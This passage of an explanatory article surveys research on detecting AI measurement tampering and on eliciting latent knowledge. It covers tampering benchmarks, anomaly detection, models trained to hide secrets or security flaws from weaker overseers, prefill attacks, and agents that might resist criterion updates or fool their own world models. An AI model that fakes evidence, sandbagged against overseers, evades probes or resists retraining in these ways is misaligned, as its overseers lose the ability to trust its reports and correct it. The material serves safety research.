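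This rule predicted the outcome fairly well. Across seven combinations of task and model, no training run that started with *pr* above *b* ended with the model nearly always bluffing. Some runs that started just below the threshold also recovered. On a logic task with *pr* at 95% of *b*, the share of honest answers in four runs fell to 6–48%, then rose to 68–85% because the model got better at proving its honest answers, which raised *p*. In a comparison that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, the model gained nothing by improving, and all four runs collapsed into bluffing.

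Simply raising the reward for finding bugs led to false alarms. When *pr* was three times *b*, two code models ended up calling about half of all correct programs buggy. Learning about faulty programs also changed a model's answers about correct ones, and vice versa. With *pr* at 1.25 times *b*, one model recognized only 26% of faulty programs after ten training steps, because it was also learning to approve correct ones. When training included no correct programs, it recognized 92%, but by step 30 it called every correct program buggy. Starting with a high reward and lowering it once the model had improved worked better. On a harder version of the logic task, this kept the model's honesty rate at or above 67%, at a reward level where it otherwise fell to between 4% and 15%.

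For a reporter, *p* would be the chance that people can confirm a correct report of tampering. If they can confirm one in a hundred, the reward for a confirmed report has to be more than a hundred times the reward for an unchecked "no tampering". If they can never confirm one, *p* is zero and no reward is large enough. Developers could choose not to reward unchecked reports of "no tampering", but then an honest reporter would get no reward when the vault was safe.

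The bluffing models still had the knowledge they failed to report. On the easier version of the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activations before training and applied it unchanged to the ten models that later collapsed. It still ranked the two kinds of problem in the right order in 92% to 99% of comparisons.

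## Can tampering be detected from inside the model?

Bottman and Oblomkov already knew the right answers, so they could train a classifier to find what bluffing models failed to report. The vault's owner has no labeled examples of tampering that fooled everyone, so she needs a detector that learns from the cases she understands. Researchers hope this is possible because good readings have a different cause when the diamond is safe than when somebody has faked them. An accurate predictor may have to represent those causes. If so, a detector could look for the difference in the predictor's calculations, without relying on its answers.

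### What tampering might leave behind

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes two differences that a detector might use.

One sign of tampering is disagreement between sensors. If an attempt to hack two cameras succeeds on only one, the cameras disagree. When an honest plan fails, all the readings usually turn bad together, because the diamond is gone and every sensor registers its absence.

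The other difference is why the readings agree. When the diamond is in the vault, its image, hardness and shine all look right because one object causes all three, whereas a faker has to arrange each of them. Similarly, the predictor may normally work out once whether the diamond is there and use the result for every forecast, but reach its forecasts in a different way when somebody has faked the readings.

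Neither difference is guaranteed. Some kinds of tampering might never fail visibly, and the predictor might not calculate anything that corresponds to "the diamond is there". Evidence of attempted tampering is also hard to interpret when there is an outside thief, because it would exist whether the AI successfully defended the sensors or the thief beat it.

### A vault written in code

To test these ideas, Roger and colleagues modeled the vault in short Python programs. Each program starts with a list that represents the vault and contains a Diamond object. A protector and a robber run code that can change the list and the functions around it. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed description of the vault includes the word "Diamond". The diamond is safe if a Diamond object is still in the list.

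In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as the diamond and rewrites the vault's functions so that they always report a diamond's shine and always describe the vault as containing a diamond. The robber then removes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

The protector and robber run code built from 29 easy templates and 76 hard ones. Programs built only from easy templates never give three good measurements when the diamond is gone, so they form the trusted set of 5,000 examples. The untrusted set has 20,000 examples and also uses the hard templates. In 40% of the untrusted examples, the diamond is safe and all three measurements are good. In 10%, all three are good but the diamond is gone. All three are bad in 35%, and they disagree in the remaining 15%. A detector's designer is allowed to see the measurements for the untrusted examples, but not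 whether the diamond is safe.

Three more datasets have the same structure:

| Dataset | Measurements | What they stand for | How fakes arise | Trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | What an auditor learns from a bank's website, a phone call and transaction records | An AI in the story met its profit target | The AI forges the evidence | Stories in simple language, with less variety |
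| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The original text met a particular condition | Instructions triggered by other conditions add similar features | Texts without such confusing instructions |
| Function correctness | Results of several tests | A program is correct | A faulty program passes every test | Programs of at most four lines |

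GPT-4 wrote the stories in that dataset and predicted what the auditor would find. It also produced the ground-truth labels for whether the AI had really made the money, so those labels could be wrong.

### Training without examples of fakes

The team first trained a small language model on each dataset to predict the measurements. They used two simple detectors as baselines. The simplest was such a model trained only on the trusted set, where good measurements always mean a good outcome, in the hope that it would learn about the outcome. The other used the predictor's confidence that all the measurements would be good, since it may be less confident about fakes.

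*Probing for evidence of tampering* uses failed attempts. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The method has four steps:

1. Train the predictor on both the trusted and untrusted sets.
2. Pick out the untrusted examples whose measurements disagree. The coded vault has about 3,000.
3. Train a probe to distinguish these from the trusted examples, where nobody has tampered.
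4. Apply the probe to untrusted examples whose measurements are all good, and treat those that resemble the disagreeing examples as suspicious.

The probe's training data contains no labeled examples of successful tampering, so the probe can work only if the predictor represents successful and failed tampering in similar ways.

*Exclusion fine-tuning* relies on the shared cause. Suppose the predictor forecasts "all three good" either because it detects the diamond or because it detects a separate sign of tampering with each measurement. The team keeps training the forecasts of individual measurements on all the data, but stops training the overall forecast on untrusted examples with three good measurements. Only those examples require the predictor to combine the signs of tampering into "all three good". The connection from those signs to the overall forecast may then weaken, while training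 on the trusted set maintains the connection from the diamond. If so, the overall forecast will be lower for a fake than for a real success.

The team also tried a "dirtiness" probe, trained to distinguish trusted from untrusted examples with good measurements, on the theory that fakes look stranger than real successes. A fourth method removes from the activations the information that all the measurements are good, then trains a probe on what is left, using the trusted set.

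### How well did the detectors work?

Roger and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each detector ranked real successes above fakes when all the measurements were good. On the coded vault, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. All four methods beat the baselines.

The ceiling was a probe trained on the true outcomes, which real developers wouldn't have. The paper is inconsistent about how close the methods came to it on the coded vault and the stories. Its discussion says the best ones almost matched the ceiling on both, while its detailed results say none came close on either. On the stories, the ceiling probe was nearly perfect, the three probing methods beat the baselines, and exclusion fine-tuning did badly. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering also beat the baselines but remained well below the ceiling.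 No method beat the baselines on function correctness.

Disagreement between measurements is weaker evidence of attempted tampering in the last two datasets. A program that passes four tests and fails one is usually an ordinary program with a bug, not a failed attempt to fool the tests. The detection methods' failures on these datasets may therefore reflect unrealistic data more than bad methods, though Roger and colleagues expect their simple methods to fail in some important real cases too.

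Developers would also need a cutoff score. The team modeled the scores on the coded vault as two overlapping bell curves, without using the true outcomes, and chose a cutoff meant to let through 5% of the fakes. The tampering-evidence probe let through 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%. If the two curves were equally wide, an AUROC of 0.93 would mean that the tampering-evidence probe's cutoff also rejected about 38% of the real successes. Among untrusted examples with good measurements, it would reduce the share of fakes from 20% to about 1.5%. That would greatly improve the data for training an AI, but it would still leave a lot of fakes if each one is a catastrophe.

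In further tests, the detectors did about as well on kinds of code they had never seen in training, which suggests that they might catch new forms of tampering. But replacing Python's keywords and symbols with random letters also made little difference, so the models were probably relying more on patterns in the data than on an understanding of Python. Exclusion fine-tuning may work for a different reason than intended, since a version without the training on individual measurements for the excluded examples scored 0.90, about the same as the full method.

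Most importantly, nothing in the benchmark tries to evade detection. The fakes come from fixed templates, but an AI trained against a probe could learn to produce fakes that the probe misses. It could also stop producing the visible failures needed to train the probe. Roger and colleagues suggest having people stage partial tampering, or training a copy of the AI to tamper in a safer environment.

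They consider tampering the most promising part of the ELK problem because these clues are available, and they think detecting it would be enough to oversee quite powerful AI on many tasks. A later reviewer disagreed, arguing that people can't build measurements that are robust and redundant enough for most of the important tasks they want advanced AI to do. The reviewer also found some of the datasets convoluted and the line between measurement tampering and specification gaming too blurred. The difficulty of building good measurements is a fair objection to relying on such detectors everywhere, but it matters less for a vault or a power plant, where much of what people care about is concrete and easy to measure.

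Few researchers used the benchmark at first, and only two papers had cited it when the review appeared. One user published a trained predictor for the coded vault so that others could try new methods on it.

### Looking for the usual reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which ARC proposed in 2022, generalizes the idea that good readings can have different causes. Developers would first explain how the predictor's calculations produce forecasts of a safe-looking diamond on the trusted set. When the predictor forecasts one for a new plan, they would check whether that explanation still applies and flag the plan if it doesn't.

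If a robber swaps the diamond for a good fake, the explanation no longer applies. Like the secretly replaced chair, the fake looks right only because somebody chose a good match. Even an atom-for-atom copy would be an anomaly, because strong forces normally hold a diamond's atoms in place, and here somebody has replaced them all. ARC suggests that if the diamond stays on camera for entirely the normal reason, it may be reasonable to say that nobody has stolen it.

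Let *f(x)* be the predictor's confidence that the diamond will look safe in case *x*, and let *E[f]* be the average of *f* on the trusted set. For a new case *x\**, the method measures how much of the difference *f(x\*) − E[f]* comes from the mechanisms that explain ordinary variation in *f*. A case is anomalous if those mechanisms leave much of the difference unexplained, regardless of how unusual the case looks.

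The method could also apply to a model that gives honest forecasts during training only to avoid being modified, then lies when it has the chance. Both behaviors might use the same parts of the network, but the honest forecasts would vary with the model's beliefs about the world, and the lies with its strategy.

This approach depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have. Even with one, finding explanations for a large network might be impossible. A method that flags every new cause of good readings would also raise constant false alarms, because some new causes are harmless. For example, if the owner moves the diamond to a sturdier pedestal, the readings may look good for a slightly different reason. ARC expects developers to respond to an alarm by shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case. It acknowledges that this won't always be enough,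 because a shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or people might be unable to judge the flagged case.

### Detecting a change of method

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simpler detectors that look for unusual activations and don't require an explanation. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions correctly when one group of names appeared in the prompt and to use a faulty rule when another group appeared. The detectors were trained on easy questions with names from the first group, then had to flag when a model used the faulty rule on hard questions with names that were not in their training data.

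The best detector that learned only from trusted examples had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Another detector, which also used the unlabeled test cases, averaged 0.94 and 0.79. But a detector that has to catch a catastrophe the first time it happens won't have such cases to use.

Detection varied widely between tasks. It was often close to perfect on arithmetic. On questions about city populations and on judging a text's sentiment, Llama's average scores were 0.49 and 0.53, close to guessing, even though it had learned to use the faulty rules on those tasks. Part of the gap between the two models arose because Llama usually changed its behavior less when the name changed, and smaller changes tended to be harder to detect.

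An earlier version of the task used only two names, Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. With more names, scores fell or stayed level on every task but one, and many fell a lot. The detectors based on activations also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so combining several of them would add little protection.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake but need to improve before anyone relies on them for serious risks. Their results don't settle whether ARC's proposal would work, because an unusual pattern of activations is only a rough proxy for a change in the reason behind a forecast.

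### Estimating a one-in-a-trillion failure

In 2024, ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed a use for a detector that hardly ever catches tampering. Its main example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm. A *catastrophe detector*, *C*, outputs 1 if it classifies a suggested action as causing such harm and 0 otherwise. Let *M(x)* be the assistant's suggestion for project *x*. ARC wants to estimate the probability that *C(M(x))* = 1 when *x* is drawn from a broad distribution of projects, even if nobody has found a project that triggers the detector.

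The detector would be a weaker AI that developers trust, with several advantages over the assistant. It could spend longer examining each part of an action, question the assistant and look for contradictions, run its own experiments, and flag anything it doesn't understand.

ARC describes two ways this could fail. The assistant might be so much more capable that it finds harmful actions the weaker AI can't recognize. The weaker AI might also flag harmless actions by mistake, just as small changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. If a safe assistant produced such actions more often than a deceptive one made mistakes, the estimate couldn't distinguish the two assistants.

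A detector that almost always misses harmful actions could still be useful. Suppose an AI that guards the vault tampers with the cameras so well that the detector catches it once in a trillion attempts. Ordinary testing would need about a trillion attempts to reveal one case. But if developers could estimate the probability of detection from the network's structure, they could train the AI to lower it without any examples of sophisticated tampering.

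A low rate of detected tampering doesn't mean that tampering is rare, because the rate is the probability of tampering multiplied by the chance of detection when it happens. An AI that tampers in 1% of cases, with a one-in-ten-billion chance of detection each time, has a one-in-a-trillion rate of detected tampering. Training could halve that rate by making the AI tamper half as often or by making its tampering half as likely to be detected. If some kinds of tampering are undetectable and the AI knows which, it can reduce the rate to zero by using only those.

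The estimates are also hard to make. Suppose the detector flags an action only if 20 features are present at once, and each is present 1% of the time. If the features always occur together, the chance of a flag is 1%. If they are independent, it is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. ARC shows how an estimate can miss such connections. If a network computes the same complicated yes-or-no function in two successive layers and compares the results, they always match. A method that models one layer at a time may treat the results as two independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of a match. In experiments up to that point, ARC's methods had not beaten importance sampling, which tests more of the inputs likely to cause trouble and then corrects the estimate for that bias.

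ARC admitted that it did not know how to build a detector that would have a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe, but that a useful AI could almost always avoid triggering. It had given this problem lower priority because it thought the estimation methods were more likely to fail. It planned to address the problem by using mechanistic anomaly detection to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that look harmless because the AI chose them to look that way. But that method still needed a definition of "explanation".

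### Models trained to keep secrets

Other researchers train models to hide something and then test ways to uncover it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of secretive model for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another follows a coded instruction in its prompt without revealing what it means. The third gives advice that fits the user's gender but denies knowing the gender. A smaller model acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret with help from various techniques.

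The most successful techniques didn't look inside the model. In a *prefill attack*, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a similar technique, the model continues the user's side of the conversation. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time with the coded instruction and the user's gender, but did much worse with the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed the word itself. Asking for the word in another language helped.

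Reading the models' activations also helped, but less. A model asked directly for its secret can refuse without using the secret, so its activations may contain little trace of it. This might be less of a problem with tampering, since a predictor has to account for a frozen camera to forecast its footage. But a prefill attack relies on the model being able to put its secret into words, which a predictor of camera footage might not be able to do.

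An earlier draft of the study reported much better results from activations for the secret-word model. That model's training data was all related to the secret, so the activations were biased toward the word. The advantage disappeared once Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ordinary conversations. Secrets that researchers implant can be unrealistically easy to find, and these auditors also knew what kind of secret to look for.

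Finke and colleagues gave their resistant model, published in October 2026, the task of finding security flaws in computer code. It hides the kinds of flaw that a weaker model, standing in for the overseer, usually can't find. Its designers trained it first to do this, then to keep doing it under repeated questioning, and finally to keep doing it after further training. The table shows how often three models reported the hard flaws:

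| | Original model | Model that hides its ability until it sees a password | Resistant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 71.2% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of questioning by the weaker model | 76.5% | 39.2% | 0% |
| Short training on unrelated conversations | 32.0% | 31.4% | 3.3% |
| Very short training on the weaker model's answers | 23.5% | 61.4% | 7.8% |

The original model's scores fell because training on the weaker model's answers made it worse at the task. The resistant model also changed with enough training. It reported 40% of the hard flaws after eight times as much training on unrelated conversations, and its resistance to training on the weaker model's answers failed soon after the amount of training shown in the table.

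Finke and colleagues didn't test methods that read activations, such as activation oracles. These are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which makes them close to the reporter that ELK calls for. The resistant model also writes out the hidden flaws in its reasoning, so anyone who could read that reasoning would find them, but the overseer in the test wasn't allowed to.

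These secretive models resemble a dishonest reporter more than an AI that fakes camera footage, because they withhold facts and no measurements are involved. Researchers can check those facts independently, so they can tell when an attempt to extract them has worked. This would be much harder in the vault. If a model still reported "no tampering" after extensive extra training, the owner wouldn't know whether it was hiding something or had nothing to report. More training might not settle the question, because the resistant model eventually began to produce incoherent answers.

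## Can catastrophe be defined by the state of the world instead?

A detector or an honest reporter could reveal that good readings are fake, but it would be better still if the AI had nothing to gain by faking them. Suppose the vault's AI is scored on where the diamond is, regardless of what the footage shows or what the owner thinks. The AI would then gain nothing by putting a perfect fake on the pedestal.

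Neither the AI nor the owner can observe the diamond's location directly, so in practice the criterion has to apply to the AI's own model of the world. It accepts a plan if the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault. The camera still supplies evidence for the model, but a good picture is no longer enough for the criterion to accept a plan.

### From observations to beliefs

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey argues that reinforcement learning can only produce agents that maximize expected reward, which isn't what people want. He considers replacing the reward with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations. He also proposes an agent that starts out unsure which utility function is right and learns from experience, though its designers must still tell it what counts as evidence.

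A utility function that scores the history still receives only what the agent can see, as the forum post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* points out. Everitt and colleagues found a solution that works in theory. Because the history includes the agent's actions, designers could reward the agent only if it has followed a sequence of steps known to do the job, so an agent that stopped to tamper with the camera would get nothing. But designers who know the right steps could program them directly, and the owner wants an AI that finds plans she couldn't.

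*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent infer a model of its environment from its history, then calculate utility from the states of that model. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. When they are out of sight, he relies on his beliefs about them to judge how they are. He wants them to be well, so he avoids anything that would give him false beliefs about them.

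### Why the agent keeps its camera clear

In an earlier invented example, guarding the diamond produced reassuring footage 90% of the time, and replacing the camera feed produced it 99% of the time. Suppose also that the diamond survives half the time if unguarded, and 70% of the time if the AI replaces the feed but still tries to guard it, because the AI then can't see burglars coming.

| Plan | Chance of reassuring footage | Chance that the diamond is safe, according to the AI's model |
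|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond with a working camera | 90% | 90% |
| Replace the feed and stop guarding | 99% | 50% |
| Replace the feed and guard blind | 99% | 70% |

A planner that maximizes the middle column replaces the camera feed, while one that maximizes the last column leaves the camera alone because it needs the camera to catch burglars.

Hibbard worked through a similar case in an environment with three yes-or-no variables that usually run through a cycle of seven states, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Hibbard proves that the agent won't overwrite its observations once it has learned how the variables work. If it leaves them alone, it can work out the hidden variable exactly from what it saw one step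 earlier. If it overwrote them, it would miss the slips as they built up, and after 100 steps its guess would be right only about 66% of the time.

The argument assumes an unpredictable environment. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would place no value on further observations. Thieves are unpredictable enough to give the vault's AI a reason to keep observing. Hibbard supports the general claim with two small examples but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents.

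The incentive also gives the AI a reason to protect evidence only if the AI uses it. If the owner watches through a separate camera, the AI can't raise its score by faking what that camera shows. But it still has a reason to fool her if she would interrupt a plan that scores highly under its model.

### Could the AI change the criterion, or fool its own model?

The criterion is a program on some computer, so the AI might rewrite it to accept everything. Everitt and colleagues call this *reward function tampering*, as distinct from *input tampering*, which corrupts the information the function receives. To prevent reward function tampering, they propose that the AI judge all possible futures by its current criterion. A plan to install a criterion that accepts thefts would score badly, because the current criterion rejects the thefts that would follow.

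This can make the agent hard to correct. If it foresees that a new criterion would lead it to act differently, it has a reason to stop its designers from replacing the old one. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a second design, which has no reason to resist an update because it plans as though the current criterion will keep determining its actions.

Updating the world model raises the same problem. A model that is 90% confident of one state might store this as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained version stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A criterion based on the first number would then favor the opposite behavior, even though nothing in the vault had changed. An agent that takes this into account may try to prevent the retraining. One that plans as though it will keep its current model has no reason to, but its designers must still update the criterion along with the model.

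An agent might influence the human feedback that determines the criterion. Everitt and colleagues suggest asking what feedback people would have given if the agent had followed a policy known to be safe. In their example, an agent in a grid world can meet an expert or a fool, who disagree about what it should collect. The safe policy stays in the half of the grid where it can meet only the expert, so the agent gains nothing by consulting the fool. In the vault example, the AI would use the criterion that the owner would have chosen if it had never tried to change her mind. This approach requires a policy known to be safe and accurate predictions of what would have happened under that policy.

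Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent also has no reason to delude itself by changing its model so that it believes the diamond is safe. The agent chooses actions using its current beliefs about the future. It currently predicts that self-delusion would leave the vault empty, so it rates the plan poorly.

This is true of the planner and predictor taken together, but a planner that searches for high forecasts will also find the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the best plan has a 95% chance of keeping the diamond safe, and one plan in 100,000 is a useless one that the predictor wrongly gives a 99% chance. A planner that compares a million plans will almost certainly choose a useless one. An early version of Everitt and colleagues' paper treats this as a milder problem, because it usually makes an agent ineffective. But an ineffective guard loses the diamond, and its plan still meets the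 criterion. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) acknowledges that errors in the model become errors in the utility function.

### Which part of the model is the diamond?

A criterion about the state of the world can still be met by a fake, because recordings are part of the world too. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a utility function that depends only on the state of the world but still favors self-delusion. The state includes a device that the agent can use to alter its reward, and the function depends on the reward after the device has set it to 1. Likewise, "the stored file shows a diamond" and "a diamond is in the vault" are both claims about the world, so the designers have to write a criterion that picks out the second.

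Hibbard's agent has to learn its model, so its designers can't name a variable in advance. He proposes that they supply a specification, which could include text, images, sounds or tables of numbers, and that the agent search its model for something that matches. For a person, the specification might include a name, an address and photographs. If nothing matches, the agent fails or goes on learning. In his toy example, the specification was "the environment variable that the agent doesn't observe", and only one variable fitted. But a photograph of the diamond would fit a good glass copy just as well.

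Everitt and colleagues encounter the same difficulty in another of their grid worlds, where an agent gets a reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area and can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Rewarding the agent for its beliefs instead of what it sees removes the benefit of the pictures, but only if the reward function can tell beliefs about diamonds from beliefs about pictures of diamonds. The agent's model has to represent both, and there may be no clear boundary between them.

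The model's beliefs also have to include the actual state of the diamonds. In the grid world, the agent can later clear its view, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict future observations. It would not help if the view were blocked for good, as with the vault's frozen camera. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when the task is clearly complete, so that it has a reason to preserve the evidence. A catastrophe criterion could similarly reject any plan that would leave the model unsure about the diamond's state.

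Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why it is so hard to specify the link between a model and the world. People care about things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about how those things really are. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out. Yet "happiness" and "friend" are variables in a human's model of the world, and some of these variables, such as "ghosts", correspond to nothing real, so an AI could not fulfill a goal of making ghosts happy.

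An AI that uses the human model of the world will predict badly wherever people are wrong, but a better model may not define the things people care about. A diamond is an easier case than happiness, since anybody with a good model of the world will probably notice that hard, transparent lumps of carbon have a lot in common. Catastrophe criteria for more powerful systems would have to cover people as well as diamonds.

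The criterion has to make the AI act on what the word "diamond" refers to, so the designers can't rely only on a modern language model's understanding of the word. If the AI's score depends on how often the owner presses a button, the AI may know exactly what she means by "keep my diamond safe" and still work only to get the button pressed.

### How labels bring approval back

The obvious way to connect the criterion to the right part of the model is to learn the connection from human labels. People watch footage from many cases and mark whether the diamond is safe, and training finds a function of the AI's beliefs that matches their answers.

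As with a reporter, training could produce a human simulator instead. The criterion would then accept whatever the labelers would approve, even though it appeared to be about the world, and the AI would again have a reason to fake the footage.

In Wentworth's example, an AI shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks which they prefer. In some worlds a genocide is taking place, but the pictures rarely show it. When mass graves do appear, usually in news reports, the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* draws the general lesson that an AI trained only on such rankings will optimize people's estimates of what they value.

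Asking people to rank actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem. They would have to predict everything each action leads to, using a model of the world that may be wrong. Their model may not even be able to represent the action, just as a premodern one couldn't have represented genetic engineering.

Better labels would help with some of this, though even perfect labels wouldn't rule out a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that a different answer is better, so that small inconsistencies between people do no damage. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, and developers could recheck the few examples that influence training unusually strongly. The required accuracy depends on how much data training needs. With 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 may be tolerable, while a billion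 examples would require a rate of about one in a billion.

### Proving that a plan is safe

Instead of learning the criterion from labels, people could write it down, along with the world model it applies to. Dalrymple and colleagues take this approach, defining a *guaranteed safe* AI system by three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its environment. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

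For the vault, the specification might forbid any state in which the diamond is outside the building. The world model would describe the doors, the locks and what a thief can do. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and loops the footage would still violate the specification, which depends on where the diamond is rather than on what the footage shows.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the model. Suppose the verifier shows that the chance of theft is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something a thief could use. The overall chance of theft could then be about 1%, and proving a tighter bound would hardly reduce it. Andrew Dickson argues more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, so at best they give guarantees about rough approximations of what an AI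 will do.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model only as detailed as the specification and the setting need. Where possible, it should overestimate what could go wrong. For example, if nobody knows how quickly a thief can open a lock, the model can treat the lock as opening instantly. This works well for a vault with one door. Cautious assumptions are harder to use when the harm could come through anything an AI tells people, because almost every sentence would be forbidden if the model allowed for every possible reaction to it.

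Writing the world model by hand also makes it easier to identify which part represents the diamond, because the designers put that part there. If the world is too complicated for people to describe and an AI has to learn the model instead, identifying that part becomes a problem again.

### Separating what is true from what people say

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a learned model that would be safer to consult. This "Scientist AI" would explain observations instead of pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate possible explanations for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

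This approach treats a written statement as an observation to be explained, since the writer may have been lying or mistaken. Suppose a bribed guard writes "diamond safe" in the log every night, although thieves succeed on 5% of nights. A model that imitates the log will always output "safe", while one that has inferred why the guard writes this will still give a 5% chance of theft.

A system like this has no reason of its own to please an overseer, which removes one source of false passes. It still has to connect the question "Is the diamond safe?" with the right part of its theories. If its data never include a case where everybody was fooled and the truth later came out, "the diamond is safe" and "people would conclude that the diamond is safe" may explain the data equally well. A preference for simple theories might favor the first, but that preference didn't solve the problem for reporters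 when translation was more complicated than simulating a human. The guardrail also has to cope with a planner that searches for actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates.

### What a law leaves to investigators

A legal definition can refer to the world without specifying how any model represents it. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most capable models will materially contribute to one of the large-scale harms described earlier. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

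Nobody can satisfy this definition by looping a video, but somebody still has to find out how many people were hurt, what the damage cost and whether the model materially contributed. Investigators can interview witnesses, examine bodies and seize computers, and they can choose what to examine after the event, so they are much harder to fool than a fixed set of sensors. The US government's case against Volkswagen benefited from this flexibility, because researchers had measured the exhaust outside the test setting the software was designed to recognize.

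The vault's AI needs a verdict before it acts, when there is nothing yet to investigate. The Act's definition of risk also has to be applied in advance, so in practice a developer judges the risk from its own tests and forecasts. After an incident, developers generally have 15 days from discovery to report it, so an incident that nobody discovers has no reporting deadline. The Act does cover some attempts to prevent discovery. A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring can count as a critical safety incident if this happens outside a test and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

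### Safe for the ordinary reason

Christiano and colleagues would avoid most of the difficult definitions by aiming only for *narrow elicitation*, which means getting honest answers to questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. For an AI that looks after people, the main question is whether the people on camera look safe for the ordinary reason, that they are safe and the cameras work. As in mechanistic anomaly detection, the same picture is suspect if it has a different cause.

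Borderline cases matter less for a catastrophe criterion than for a full definition of a good life. Christiano and colleagues argue that if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. A criterion could therefore reject unclear cases, though this would produce some false alarms. For instance, a brain implant that treats tremors breaks the usual explanation for how someone moves their hands, but the person may be delighted with it.

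They test the idea on a strawberry. Suppose an AI has to put a strawberry on a plate, and it builds one atom by atom. Nobody has defined which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so whether this is really one may have no clear answer. People can instead ask how it got there. An ordinary strawberry can be traced back through earlier seeds and plants to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual, and nobody doubts that this was a strawberry plant. The built strawberry has no such history. In the vault, the owner could trace the object on the pedestal back to the diamond she bought.

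Asking about causes also works for the secretly replaced chair, even if someone swaps it one tiny piece at a time and people can't agree whether it is still the same chair.

Christiano and colleagues also consider cases where people's concepts are wrong. In one example, ten guests fall ill after a party, and the overseers blame miasma, a harmful vapor, while the AI knows about viruses. The AI could reasonably say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If a poisoner had gone through the guest list instead, the pattern of illness would be the same, but the AI should say that no miasma was present. They wouldn't count a wrong answer here as a clear failure, since the human concept is too vague. Their approach therefore doesn't define Wentworth's ghosts, but it doesn't need to as long as the important questions are about things like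 food and injuries.

### Leaving the hard questions to future selves

Christiano and colleagues propose that a powerful AI keep people safe for now and let them decide what it should do in the long run. People today can't judge what should happen in a thousand years, but they can judge which of several possible versions of themselves tomorrow they would rather trust. For example, they could easily choose a version that got fed over one that missed a meal because of something the AI did.

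The AI would predict these choices as a chain. Today's person picks the future self they most want to decide for them. That self picks another, and so on for many steps, with each person able to learn and grow wiser. They may also choose somebody else, or a machine. The AI then selects the action that the last person in the chain would favor. It can do this without knowing in detail what that person will want, as long as it keeps people safe, gains resources and influence on their behalf, and leaves them free to decide later how to use these.

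This works only if an AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it pursues complicated plans, and if people can accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to decide. Small errors can also accumulate. If each daily choice had an unnoticed one-in-10,000 chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one such error in ten years would be about 31%. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, because people always depend on themselves to act sensibly the next day.

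The AI must also answer conditional questions, such as what someone would say next week if it took one action now and another tomorrow. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure whether it's reasonable to require this, but they think it may be possible because any AI that plans far ahead has to consider such scenarios at least implicitly.

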